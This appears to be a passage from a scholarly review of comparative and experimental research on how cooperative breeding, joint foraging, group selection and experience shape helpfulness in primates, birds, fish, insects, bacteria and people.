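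This group service test uses a board on sloping rails outside the cage. An animal can bring the board up to the wire mesh by pulling a handle, but the board slides away as soon as the animal lets go. A food bowl stands either near the handle or more than two arms' lengths further along. An animal holding the handle can eat from the near bowl but cannot reach the far one, so food in the far bowl goes to another group member or to nobody. The test has five phases.

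1. Habituation: the experimenter fixes the board against the mesh until all the animals take food from it.
2. Tolerance: the experimenter offers 35 treats one at a time and records how evenly the group members obtain them.
3. Training: each animal learns to pull the handle, hold it and take food from the near bowl.
4. Giving: the experimenter puts food in the far bowl. Five sessions of 70 trials alternate with five control sessions in which the far bowl stays empty. After every fifth trial the experimenter puts food in the near bowl, to check that the animals are still interested.
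5. Blocking: in groups that are still giving, the experimenter covers the far bowl with a fine grid. The animals can see and smell the food, but none of them can take it.

An animal that pulls in play should pull as often in the control sessions as in the test sessions. When the grid is in place, an animal that pulls because it cannot resist the sight of food should keep pulling, while one that pulls to feed others should gradually stop. A group's score is the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which food reached another member, counting only donors that pulled significantly more in tests than in controls. By then the animals had had 210 trials to learn that pulling brought them nothing.

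### Fifteen primate species compared

Callitrichids and children gave the most, and chimpanzees gave far less. The lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials in their last regular session. In the last two sessions, Japanese macaques passed on food only seven times in 140 trials, and lion-tailed macaques never did.

Burkart and colleagues tested eight predictors of these differences, one at a time, while allowing for shared ancestry. They compared the models using AICc, a measure of fit that includes a penalty for complexity. The table shows the difference in AICc between each model and the best one, first for the 14 nonhuman species and then with the children included.

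| Predictor | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Allomaternal care | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance at food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split and re-form | 23.8 | 29.4 |

By the usual conversion, a gap of 16 means the data favour the better model by about 3,000 to 1. Species with pair bonds or high tolerance also gave more, but neither factor had a significant effect once the model included allomaternal care. Species with larger brains gave less. The children's score was 0.85 standard deviations from the line Burkart and colleagues fitted to the other species, so humans fit the primate pattern.

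The researchers also looked at who fed whom. Male chimpanzees did not feed each other more than chance would predict, which suggests that bonds between males do not explain giving. Marmoset breeding pairs fed each other less than expected. The lion tamarin pair did favour each other, but when the experimenters removed the breeding female, the rest of the group still delivered food in 90 per cent of trials.

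The odds of 3,000 to 1 rank the eight predictors on one set of scores, and those scores come from few animals. The human score comes from 21 children from Zurich, the chimpanzee score from a single group of 29, and the siamang score from a family of three. The three callitrichid species presumably inherited shared care from a common ancestor, so their high scores may reflect a single evolutionary change. The correction for ancestry does little about this, because the scores showed hardly any trace of ancestry and the analysis therefore treated the species as almost independent. Callitrichids also differ from the other species in many other ways, including having twins and small bodies.

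Results from other groups are mixed. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave thirteen bonobos the group service test and another food-giving task, and the adults did not help in either. The cooperative breeding hypothesis predicts this, since bonobos don't breed cooperatively. The rival self-domestication hypothesis treats helpfulness as a by-product of selection against aggression, so it predicts the opposite for bonobos, which have a reputation for tolerance. However, *Prosociality in a despotic society* reports giving in 68.8 per cent of trials in a group with a strict dominance hierarchy. This result is hard to explain under either hypothesis, because both treat tolerance as part of what leads to helpfulness.

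### Male and female helpers

If shared care makes species more helpful, differences in care within a species might have similar effects. Burkart (2015, *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*) analysed 49 common marmosets in 11 family groups. Groups with more adult female helpers gave less food in the group service test and shared access to food less evenly. The number of male helpers made no detectable difference.

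Burkart explains this by the different breeding prospects of male and female helpers. A female who breeds in her home group needs the same carers as the dominant female, who often responds with aggression that ends in a miscarriage or a dead infant. A male can mate outside the group or wait to inherit a breeding position, so he poses less of a threat. Marmosets therefore depend on each other to raise young but compete over who breeds. This fits the theoretical result that competition within a group can cancel the benefits of helping neighbours.

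Male helpers gave more if they had helped to raise more infants, but female helpers did not. In the more conservative analysis, which left out groups that gave in nearly every trial, this finding rests on only seven male helpers. The experienced males were also older, so age might explain their generosity. Burkart adds that the whole pattern could be due to the animals' breeding plans rather than the care they provide.

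### Whether marmosets mean to help

In *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, Burkart and van Schaik (2020) looked for signs that marmosets deliver food with the goal of feeding others, rather than through a reflex that evolved for feeding infants. They used criteria that other researchers had developed to decide whether an ape's gesture is deliberate.

The first criterion is flexibility. Adult marmosets are more likely to share food that is new to an infant, or food from a puzzle box they have watched the infant fail to open. They can also give food by pulling a tray, which they don't have to do in the wild. The second criterion is attention to an audience. Marmosets pull more when a partner can receive the food, and they make more food calls when others are within earshot but out of sight. The third is persistence until the goal is reached. In the group service test, the donor holds the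 board until the other animal has taken the food. In a similar task with two animals, a donor that has pulled food within a partner's reach looks back at the partner if it doesn't take the food.

Burkart and van Schaik cite earlier work that compared how much food adult marmosets shared with an infant when alone with it and when other group members were watching. The adults shared more when they were alone with the infant. If they had been sharing to impress the group or to avoid being driven out, they should have shared more when watched. The result is what we would expect if each adult had an interest in the infant being fed but was content to let another adult feed it.

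Burkart and van Schaik accept that any single sign could have a simpler explanation, and their case depends on several signs agreeing. Together, the signs show fairly well that the animal wants the food to reach its partner, but it is harder to say why. A donor might value the partner's welfare, or it might just find it rewarding to watch a group member eat.

### Objections and replies

*Cognitive consequences of cooperative breeding?* (Thornton and McAuliffe, 2015) was the first detailed critique of the hypothesis. Thornton and McAuliffe reviewed the abilities that its supporters credit to shared care, such as teaching, coordination and learning from others, and found no compelling evidence that these were unique to cooperative breeders or especially demanding.

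Burkart and van Schaik replied in 2016 that they agreed about the mental demands. They argued that shared care requires a change in motivation, towards more tolerance and unprompted giving. Animals that tolerate and watch each other may do better on social tasks as a side effect, without being any cleverer. They also suggested that the hypothesis might apply only to primates.

Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016) still disagreed in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*. Much of their reply concerns brain size and learning, but three of its objections are relevant to helpfulness.

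They argue first that the hypothesis confuses allomaternal care with care by non-parents. Fathers help raise the young in most birds and in some monkeys that have no other helpers. The predictor in the 2014 comparison includes care by fathers, so the results may reflect two-parent families as much as cooperative breeding.

They also propose a simpler mechanism. Parents in many species respond to infants because of hormonal changes and the infant's begging or appearance. Helpers could respond through the same system, and if they do, there is no reason to expect a general concern for others. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues partly accept this in a later paper, *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025). They suggest that cooperation outside infant care uses the same hormonal system as infant care, and that in cooperative breeders this system is active in all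 adults and directed towards the whole group. The remaining disagreement is about how far the response extends beyond infants.

The remaining objection is that the group service test measures unrequested gifts, largely between adults, whereas Thornton and colleagues point out that wild callitrichids give food almost entirely to the young, often after begging and with some resistance. Most reported transfers between wild adults are thefts by the dominant female. Burkart and van Schaik had written that a tenth of food gifts among captive marmosets were between adults, but the abstract they cited doesn't contain the figure. Burkart's figures on gifts to the young fall between the two positions. In sharing experiments, adult marmosets give up as much as 53 per cent of the food they obtain to infants aged 10 to 16 weeks, and they offer about half of that unprompted.

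Thornton and colleagues are right that a test of something marmosets rarely do in nature is weak evidence about why the behaviour evolved. It is better evidence about whether helpfulness transfers to new situations. If animals that evolved to feed infants will also work an unfamiliar machine to feed adults, their helpfulness extends to new recipients and new actions. The test doesn't show whether it resists exploitation, because it never pairs a generous marmoset with a partner that only takes.

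### Crows and their relatives

It is hard to separate a father's care from care by other helpers in the primate data. This is easier in birds, because in many species both parents feed the young and only some species have further helpers. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, adapted the group service test for the crow family. A bird that landed on a perch tipped a seesaw and brought food within reach of the others, but had to stay on the perch until one of them took it. They tested 72 birds from eight species, all with two-parent care. Some of these species nest in colonies, which requires pairs to tolerate close neighbours.

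| Species | Breeds cooperatively | Nests in colonies | Food given, per cent of trials (by group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | yes | yes | 98 and 64 |
| Carrion crow | yes | no | 57 |
| Eurasian jackdaw | no | yes | 33 |
| Rook | no | yes | 2 |
| New Caledonian crow | probably not | no | 70 and 0 |
| Common raven | no | no | 21 |
| Large-billed crow | no | no | 16 |
| Siberian jay | no | no | 0 and 0 |

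The three groups of cooperative breeders averaged 73 per cent and the other eight groups averaged 18 per cent. Fathers help in every species, so care by the father cannot explain the difference, which partly answers Thornton and colleagues. Females landed on the perch more often if their species bred cooperatively, while males did so if their species nested in colonies.

The result for males held whichever species Horn and colleagues left out. The result for females held in only two of the eight cases, and only two of the species breed cooperatively. Individual birds also had a large influence. A single juvenile provided 95 per cent of the food in the generous group of New Caledonian crows, and only three of the twelve rooks got used to the apparatus. Across the whole study, twelve birds gave reliably more in the test than in both controls, and among them cooperative breeders landed no more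 often than the rest.

Horn and colleagues suggest that female birds in cooperatively breeding species may feed group members to get them to stay and help, and that males in colonies may give food to advertise their quality. In both cases, the birds would be cooperating for a later benefit to themselves rather than out of concern for others.

The same two cooperative species behaved differently in another task. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports that neither species helped a partner by passing it a token. The birds may not have understood what a token was worth, which Horn and colleagues think likely for the crows. In the earlier *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, five of nine magpies gave food in almost every trial of the group service test, and the other four hardly landed at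 all. The five were so quick that it is unclear whether the others would have helped.

Cooperative breeders have failed other tests as well. Horn and colleagues list meerkats, which live in groups with helpers, and cotton-top tamarins among the species in which experimenters found no tendency to help. Cotton-top tamarins did give food in the group service test and in some other experiments, so their failure could come from the task. That explanation is harder to defend for meerkats without a positive result. If researchers blame the task for every failure, no result can refute the hypothesis. Thornton and colleagues made a similar complaint and asked for a mathematical model with predictions that could turn out wrong.

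### A fish that feeds its mate

Some animals without helpers are generous to particular partners. Convict cichlids are small fish that live in pairs, and both parents guard the young for four to six weeks. In *Prosocial and antisocial choices in a monogamous cichlid with biparental care* (Satoh, Bshary and colleagues, 2021), a male could swim into either of two compartments and find the same amount of food. Choosing one of them also dropped food into a neighbouring tank, so he could help without giving up any food himself.

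The males chose at random for the first two days. From the third day, they preferred the compartment that fed the neighbour if the neighbour was their mate, but still chose at random if the neighbouring tank was empty. They also fed an unfamiliar female when their mate was out of sight. If the neighbour was a rival male, they chose the compartment that left him without food more often than chance. They did the same to the unfamiliar female when their mate was visible in a third tank. The mate couldn't see the other female, so she had no reason to encourage this choice.

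Satoh and colleagues attribute this to interdependence. A male needs his mate to raise the brood, a new female may become a mate if the old one has gone, and a rival male is a threat. The experiment had only ten to twelve males in each condition, but it changed the recipient while keeping the male, the tank and the food the same, which comparisons between species can't do. It also suggests that helpfulness doesn't require cooperative breeding and that raising young with one partner can be enough, though these males helped only useful partners and deprived everyone else.

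### Shared care in human evolution

Shared care may have had a special role in human history, whatever its effects in fish or birds. Humans have larger brains, more helpless infants and longer childhoods than other apes, and they cooperate more intensively. Each of these traits could have encouraged the others, so Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues ask which came first.

The argument for shared care is mainly about how fast a population can replace itself. Across primates, species with larger brains mature later and reproduce more slowly. Burkart and colleagues estimate that if primate mothers had no help, births could not keep up with deaths in a species with a brain larger than about 665 cubic centimetres. Female gorillas have brains of about 434 cubic centimetres and humans about 1,213, almost twice the limit. Help lets a mother wean earlier and have her next child sooner, so human ancestors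 with helpers could evolve larger brains. Some fossil evidence is consistent with this. Teeth suggest that australopithecines, early human relatives with small brains, already weaned their young early, and that *Homo erectus* relied on shared care before brains reached their modern size.

The paper's arguments against the alternatives vary in strength. Walking upright is an unlikely trigger, because it came millions of years before brains began to develop in the modern human way. Better food would have supplied energy, but would not by itself have shortened the time between births. Some researchers think early birth was an advantage because it exposed the growing brain to more experience. Burkart and colleagues reply that premature babies do worse later, even in a study of 1.2 million Danish children that adjusted for illness and family background. But modern premature babies are a poor model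 for gradual evolutionary change, because selection would have had time to adapt infants to earlier birth.

The population argument supports the view that human ancestors had help before they had very large brains. It is weaker evidence about motives, because kinship, exchange or punishment of those who refuse could also have kept helpers at work. Thornton and colleagues point out that help does not lead to large brains on its own, since callitrichids have small brains for their size and use the help to have more offspring. The 2025 version allows for this by making shared care a precondition for large brains rather than their cause.

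### Foraging that requires a partner

In 2012, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published the interdependence hypothesis, which focuses on adults rather than infants. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera summarise its two steps.

The first step began perhaps two million years ago, when early humans came to depend on food they could get only with a partner, possibly because ground-dwelling monkeys were eating the fruit that humans preferred. Depending on partners gave foragers a stake in their partners' survival. Foragers could also choose whom to work with, so someone who grabbed all the meat after a hunt would have trouble finding a partner for the next one. Selection therefore favoured people who could agree on a goal, do their part and divide the food peacefully.

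In the second step, from about 150,000 years ago, people lived in larger groups that competed with each other. Members now depended on their whole group, including people they hardly knew. They developed shared norms for everyone in the group and came to regard outsiders as competitors or freeloaders. This environment widened cooperation within groups but limited it between them, much as convict cichlids help a mate and deprive a rival.

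This hypothesis concerns animals that cannot feed themselves without a partner. Humans were the only such species in the 2014 comparison, so it did not test the effect of obligatory joint foraging. Cooperative hunting was a very poor predictor in the table of primate predictors, but only two of the nonhuman species hunt cooperatively, chimpanzees and capuchins, and chimpanzees at least find most of their food alone.

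### Dividing rewards after joint work

If joint foraging shaped human motives, working together should make people share more than finding food by luck does. Katharina Hamann and colleagues tested this in 2011 with pairs of children aged about three. In one condition, the children had to pull together to bring in the rewards. In another, they worked separately, side by side, and in a third they found the rewards waiting. One child always got three rewards and the other got one, so the child with three could make the split equal by handing one over. Children did this much more often after working together than in either of the other conditions.

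Effort alone does not explain the sharing, because both children also worked in the separate-work condition, and the luckier one was less likely to share than after joint work. In earlier experiments with windfalls, children tended to divide them equally only at five to seven years old, so joint work brought out this tendency considerably earlier.

Chimpanzees in a similar experiment let a partner have food about equally often whether or not the two had worked for it together. Hamann and colleagues inferred that the human sense of fair division may have originated in sharing what people obtained by working together. The comparison among the children is strong because the experimenters varied the work and kept the unequal division the same. The evolutionary inference is weaker because, unlike chimpanzees, children have had plenty of practice at taking turns and many reminders to share by age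 three. Adults may also insist on sharing most when children play together.

The contrast between the species is also weaker in some tasks. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which subjects chose whether a bystander also got a reward. Five-year-olds were no more generous than chance, while chimpanzees behaved much like seven-year-olds, who helped only when they received the better reward themselves. Both the chimpanzees and the seven-year-olds helped more after others had been generous to them. *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* also reports helpful choices. But Tennie and colleagues found chimpanzees indifferent, which shows why a positive result needs a control for the effect on the partner. At most, these experiments support the conclusion that chimpanzees are less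 ready than children to give food unprompted, and that the size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

### Where the two accounts meet

Both hypotheses trace human helpfulness to a life in which individuals could not succeed alone, but they disagree about which shared task came first and whose behaviour selection acted on. Hrdy, Burkart and van Schaik argue that infants needed several carers, who had to want to help. Tomasello argues that adults needed partners to get food and could refuse bad ones. Partner choice is therefore central to his account. It matters little in the cooperative breeding hypothesis, since a marmoset helper has few alternatives to its own family.

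Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera concede that joint foraging can't easily explain why babies point and share attention years before they could hunt or gather. They add that shared infant care can't easily explain why adults developed norms, institutions and language, since a baby can win attention without them. They propose that the two ways of life evolved together. In their account, a mother with help could forage more productively, and her helpers shared what she brought back. Adults then found uses for skills that first served infants, and children began practising adult skills earlier. Burkart and colleagues agree that the two kinds of dependence became linked, but still consider it simpler to put infant care first, because sharing between adults evolves readily alongside it in other primates.

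It may be impossible to tell from living species whether shared infant care or joint foraging evolved first. Among primates, cooperative breeding arose in just two lineages, and only one of them took up obligatory joint foraging. A correlation between shared care and generosity also doesn't show which caused the other. Shared care might make animals tolerant and generous, but a mother can hand over her infant only if the others are already tolerant enough to be safe with it. Harsh and unpredictable environments could also produce both, since they seem to favour cooperative breeding in birds and mammals and could make animals depend on each other in other ways.

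Marmosets descend from cooperative breeders, but they also grow up among helpers and start to help while their brains are still developing. A high score in the group service test could therefore reflect inherited tendencies, early experience or both. The male helpers who gave more after raising more infants suggest that experience may matter. Researchers could separate the two influences by raising some marmosets without helpers, or by selecting for helpfulness over generations while keeping rearing conditions the same. Studies of people would be needed to show whether children with several carers become more helpful.

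## Breeding experiments: changing the conditions of selection

Comparisons between species involve animals that already differ in many ways. In a breeding experiment, a researcher divides a single stock and gives each part different living conditions or a different rule for choosing parents. If the lines differ several generations later, distant ancestry cannot be the reason. The researcher can also raise the last generation of every line in the same conditions to check that the difference isn't due to upbringing. These experiments take years with hens and would take far longer with marmosets, so most of the evidence comes from birds, insects and bacteria.

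### Selecting whole cages of hens

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, so egg producers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt to breed hens that could live together with intact beaks. The experiment began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed each father's daughters together and kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's performance, so an excellent layer in a bad cage was not bred. He kept hens from an unselected control line in individual cages.

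| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 days alive | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By generation 6, selected hens kept in groups died no more often than control hens kept alone (9.1 per cent). Most of the improvement in survival had come by generation 3. Longer lives explain most of the extra eggs. At the generation 2 laying rate, hens that survived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs, so survival alone accounts for roughly 90 of the 146 extra eggs.

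The hens in the control line lived alone, so the experiment can't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages in the same year. Better feed or a milder year might explain part of the fall in deaths. In a companion paper, also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) used a better design to compare behaviour. They housed hens with intact beaks from the selected line, the unselected line and a commercial strain in both single cages and cages of 12.

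A later paper, *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013), compared the group-selected hens with hens selected for individual output. The group-selected hens had almost perfect plumage and few or no deaths. The individually selected hens pecked each other's feathers extensively, died more often and produced less over the year.

### How selection for output can breed aggression

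Breeding from the best individual layers can reduce the number of eggs. Suppose one hen in a cage of nine lays 20 more eggs a year because she drives the others away from the food, and each of her eight cage mates lays 5 fewer. A breeder who ranks individual hens will breed from her. If nine of her daughters inherit the habit and share a cage, each gains 20 eggs by bullying but loses 40 because the other eight bully her, so each lays 20 fewer eggs a year than she would if none of them bullied. A breeder who ranks whole cages by egg production would have rejected this family.

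Muir and his co-authors measured a milder version of this in Japanese quail, which they kept in cages of 16 and weighed at 43 days. They estimated how a bird's genes affected its own weight and the weight of each cage mate. By their estimates, each gram that a bird's genes add to its own weight goes with a loss of about 0.05 grams for each of its 15 cage mates. If selection on a bird's own weight adds 1 gram to every bird directly, the average bird therefore gains only

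1 − 15 × 0.049 ≈ 0.27 grams

because its cage mates have inherited the same genes. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an earlier selection experiment on these quail. Over 23 hatches, selection only for genes that raised a bird's own weight produced no gain, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. Selection that also counted a bird's effect on its cage mates added 0.52 grams per hatch.

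Muir and colleagues then tested whether a breeder could reduce this harm just by changing which birds lived together. They ranked the birds in two lines of quail with the same statistical method, which judges each bird partly by its relatives' weights. Cagemates had the same father in one line and different fathers in the other. The quail got food once a day from a short trough, and any bird that died before weighing, usually after fighting or cannibalism, counted as zero grams.

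Weight rose by 1.30 grams per breeding cycle in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the later cycles, 6.6 per cent of birds died in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones. A bird that injures its neighbours in a family cage lowers its relatives' weights, which lowers its own ranking, whereas in a mixed cage the damage counts against other families.

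Kinship helps group selection work but may not be essential. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes flour beetle experiments in which selection among randomly formed groups changed population size, while selection among individuals did not. The same review reports a similar contrast for leaf area in *Arabidopsis*, a small weed. Plants have no feelings about their neighbours, so a response to group selection isn't evidence of concern for others.

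The same caution applies to the hens. A hen can raise her cage's output by leaving the others alone or by being tough enough to survive their pecking. Muir's rule favoured both and did not require her to actively help the others. Breeding can change pecking itself. When other researchers selected White Leghorns directly for more or less feather pecking, the high-pecking line had 3.10 bouts in the second generation and the low-pecking line had 1.37.

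### Who competes with whom

Selecting whole families of hens changed two conditions at once, because relatives lived together and cages competed with each other. In 2004, biologists in Edinburgh and Bath varied these conditions separately, using *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect human lungs. When iron is scarce, the bacterium releases a siderophore, a molecule that binds iron so that any nearby cell can absorb it. Making the molecule takes resources that a cell could otherwise use to grow. A mutant strain makes none of the main siderophore but can use what its neighbours release. The two strains are easy to count because producers form green colonies and mutants form white ones.

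Each population filled 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of producers and mutants. For high relatedness, the researchers started every tube from a single clone, so a tube held only producers or only mutants. For low relatedness, they started each tube from two clones, which in the first round meant one of each type. After a day's growth, they chose founders for the next set of tubes. To make competition global, they pooled all 12 cultures and drew from the mixture, so a tube with more cells supplied more founders. To make it local, they took the same number from every tube. They ran four populations under each of the four combinations of relatedness and competition for six rounds, or about 42 bacterial generations.

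| | Global competition | Local competition |
|---|---|---|
| High relatedness | producers increased | no significant change |
| Low relatedness | mutants increased | mutants increased |

Suppose a tube of producers grows twice as many cells as a tube of mutants, and each type fills half the tubes. Pooling the tubes makes competition global and raises the producers' share from one half to two thirds in a single round. Taking equal numbers of cells from every tube makes competition local and leaves the share at one half, because the producers' extra growth doesn't put more of their cells into the next round. Here local competition cancels the gain from helping relatives, as in Taylor's model of islands. In a mixed tube, the mutants benefit from the producers' iron and outgrow them. Even at low relatedness, producers still did better under global than local competition, because some tubes happened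 to contain only producers and grew well.

Relatedness, the scale of competition and the interaction between them explained 94 per cent of the variation in the producers' final share. This is unusually clear evidence about two features of an environment, but the researchers supplied both strains at the start. The experiment shows which strain wins under each condition, but it does not show whether the winning behaviour would have evolved from scratch.

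Local competition can also favour harmful behaviour. In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues studied strains of the same bacterium that damage others at a cost to themselves, and found that these strains did better when competition was local. A cell gains more from harming its neighbour if the two are competing for the same space.

In Taylor's model, relatedness and local competition rise together when animals move less. Boots, Childs and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour*, let both operate in Indian meal moths, whose larvae live inside their food and sometimes eat one another. They kept 15 populations for about 10 generations on food of five thicknesses. Larvae in the thickest food moved less than half as far as those in the thinnest, so they were more likely to meet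 siblings. The researchers then raised two generations from every population on standard food, put larvae in pairs and checked after four hours whether one had eaten the other.

Cannibalism was less common in the populations bred in thicker food. Taylor's cancellation would have predicted no effect, but it assumes that every local area is always full. Boots and colleagues suggest that local selection against selfishness can work when extra survivors have empty space nearby. The evidence is fairly weak. The trend loses statistical significance if any one of the five thicknesses is left out, although its slope stays similar. The thickest food also supported fewer moths, and lower density could itself change how much a larva gains from cannibalism.

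### Beetles raised without parents

Burying beetles raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal. Parents usually feed the larvae and guard the carcass, but larvae can survive without them. In *An evolutionary switch from sibling rivalry to sibling cooperation*, Rebar, Bailey and colleagues started four populations from the same stock. In two, parents cared for their young in every generation. In the other two, the researchers removed the parents before the eggs hatched.

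After 22 generations, the researchers assembled broods of ten larvae and let them grow without parents. Five larvae in each brood came from one family, and the other five were unrelated to that family or to each other. The table shows the average final weight of the unrelated larvae, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

| Origin of the unrelated larvae | With five siblings from the care line | With five siblings from the no-care line |
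|---|---|---|
| Care line | 0.146 g | 0.156 g |
| No-care line | 0.134 g | 0.158 g |

Rebar and colleagues call the no-care line cooperative because larvae of both origins grew heavier alongside siblings from that line. Its larvae also shared the benefits evenly. Weights within a brood varied by about 7 per cent when all ten larvae came from the no-care line, 12 per cent when all came from the care line and 17 per cent when the two were mixed.

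However, the no-care larvae did poorly among rivals. When raised with siblings from the care line, they ended up 8 per cent lighter than care-line larvae in the same position. When raised with siblings from their own line, they were about as heavy as care-line larvae. Cooperation therefore did worst where rivals were common, much as tit-for-tat does poorly when it is rare. Rebar and colleagues infer a tipping point, beyond which cooperative siblings encourage more cooperation and competitive siblings encourage more competition.

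The beetle larvae became rivals with parental care and cooperated without it. This need not contradict the cooperative breeding hypothesis, which is about adults who need one another to raise young. The larvae with parents competed for the parents' food, while those without parents had only each other, so both findings could reflect who depends on whom. Rebar and colleagues don't expect the same result in every species. They predict that a permanent loss of care would make the young even more likely to eat each other in species where a temporary loss already has that effect.

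It is unclear what the cooperative larvae do for one another. *Adaptive evolution of synchronous egg-hatching* (Jarrett, Rebar and colleagues, 2018) reports that broods survived better when the larvae arrived on the carcass together, and that eggs in the no-care populations evolved to hatch closer together. Larvae from these populations also have larger jaws, which may open the carcass for the whole brood. Neither change requires a larva to respond to a sibling's needs. Weight is also an incomplete measure of success, since *Kinship as a double-edged sword* reports that related burying beetle larvae grew more but died more often.

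Bladon, Pascoal and colleagues (2023) used the same populations to study how long a social tendency lasts once the conditions that favoured it have gone. In *The evolutionary demise of a social interaction*, they let parents from the no-care line stay with larvae after 42 generations without parental care. The fathers left sooner than fathers from the care line, but the mothers stayed about as long as those from the care line. In a test five generations later, larvae from the no-care line begged less.

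The mothers' persistence is impressive, but this was a weak test of it. The researchers had always removed them before they could care for larvae, so being ready to care never reduced the number of their offspring. If caring mothers had repeatedly had fewer offspring than mothers who left, the tendency might have disappeared much faster.

### Restraint and help

The animal experiments ran for about six to 48 generations. Over so few generations, selection mostly acts on differences already present in the stock, so if helpfulness didn't evolve, the stock might only have lacked suitable variation. Chance also matters in small populations, and Muir had one selected line of hens, while the beetle researchers had two populations for each condition. Selecting whole families makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer parents and increases inbreeding, so Muir and colleagues prefer to keep relatives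 together but still select individual birds.

Much of what changed in the hens, quail and moths could be restraint rather than active help. A hen that stops pecking benefits her cage mates and may give up some food, but she might take no interest in them. Counts of deaths, eggs and cannibalism wouldn't show whether she does. An experimenter could look for active help by giving the selected hens a version of the group service test. Housing them with an aggressive strain would show whether their restraint lasts among birds that lack it.

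## Studies of people: childhood, work and institutions

Researchers can change what people experience and then observe how they treat strangers. In a laboratory, they can control the experience precisely, but it lasts a few hours at most. Jobs and childhoods last for years, but their effects are harder to isolate because people usually choose their jobs, and families that raise children differently also differ in other ways. The most useful studies outside the laboratory therefore come from unusual cases in which geography, a government or a lottery determined what people experienced.

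### From repeated games to strangers

When people can earn more by cooperating in a repeated game, generous people cooperate no more than selfish ones. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tested whether practice at cooperating makes people more generous afterwards. At a Harvard laboratory, 96 people played about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma under one of two sets of rules. Under both, each player earned 4 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a cooperator whose partner defected got nothing. The table shows how the rules differed.

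| | Rules favouring cooperation | Rules favouring defection |
|---|---|---|
| Points for defecting against a cooperator | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of another round with the same partner | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Immediate gain from defecting | 1 | 2 |
| Average later loss if the partner then always defects | 21 | 0.4 |

Players mostly cooperated under the first set of rules and mostly defected under the second. Everyone then made several one-off decisions with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, people gave away 22.7 per cent of their money after the cooperative rules and 9.5 per cent after the uncooperative ones. In a trust game, the first player can send money that the experimenter triples, and the second player decides how much to return. Second players returned 33.7 per cent after the cooperative rules and 22.1 per cent after the uncooperative ones. Wealth can't explain these gaps, because the experimenters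 had adjusted starting money so both groups finished the repeated games with similar amounts.

The games seem to have changed what people wanted to do, or thought they ought to do, as well as what they expected of others. First players in the trust game expected to get back 48 points after the cooperative games and 33 after the uncooperative ones. But expecting better treatment can't explain giving more in a dictator game, because the recipient makes no decision. Dictators might still have assumed that the recipient, who had played the same kind of repeated game, was kind and deserved the money. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans, and told the dictators that the recipients had not played the earlier games. Dictators still gave more after the cooperative rules (27.4 per cent) than after the uncooperative ones (16.5 per cent).

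A gap of 11 to 13 percentage points is large for less than 20 minutes of play. No group went straight to the dictator game, so it is unclear whether cooperating made people kinder or defecting made them meaner. The rules also differed in more than how long partners stayed together. People played 10 games under the cooperative rules and 45 under the others, so those under the other rules changed partners far more often. The experimenters assigned each whole session to one set of rules, and the first experiment had only three sessions per set.

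The effect was concentrated among people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong. Each question has an obvious but incorrect answer, so the questions show who stops to think. The 31 people who got all three right showed no significant effect, which fits the theory that people who usually gain by cooperating come to do it intuitively. Other tests of that theory conflict. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment in which people had contributed more when they had to decide quickly, and found no average difference once they counted all participants. Rand's own analysis of 51 experiments had found that prompting people to deliberate reduced one-off cooperation. The carry-over could be real even if this explanation is wrong.

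Peysakhovich and Rand tested people right after the games, so they couldn't measure how long the effect lasts. They cite two earlier experiments in which the rules changed from supporting cooperation to discouraging it. Cooperation was somewhat higher just after the change, then quickly fell to a very low level, much as it did in Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand's long and short games. Peysakhovich and Rand argue that people live under the same institutions every day, which keeps renewing the habit of cooperating. That could explain why people are kind to strangers, but it also means the habit fades once the incentive is gone.

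Some experiments have found no carry-over, or a harmful one. Peysakhovich and Rand mention two. In a 2004 study by Bohnet and Huck, people were equally trusting in a one-off game whether they had previously played with one partner repeatedly or with a series of strangers. In a 2013 study by Herz and Taubinsky, people who had traded in a highly competitive market afterwards cared much less about dividing money fairly, and that effect persisted.

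### Cooperation under enforcement

Players in a repeated game police one another by withholding cooperation. In much of everyday life, an outside authority enforces cooperation instead, and this can backfire. When some Israeli daycare centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the extra time as something they could buy. If enforcement generally weakens people's own motives to cooperate, people who have cooperated under threat should be less generous once the threat is gone.

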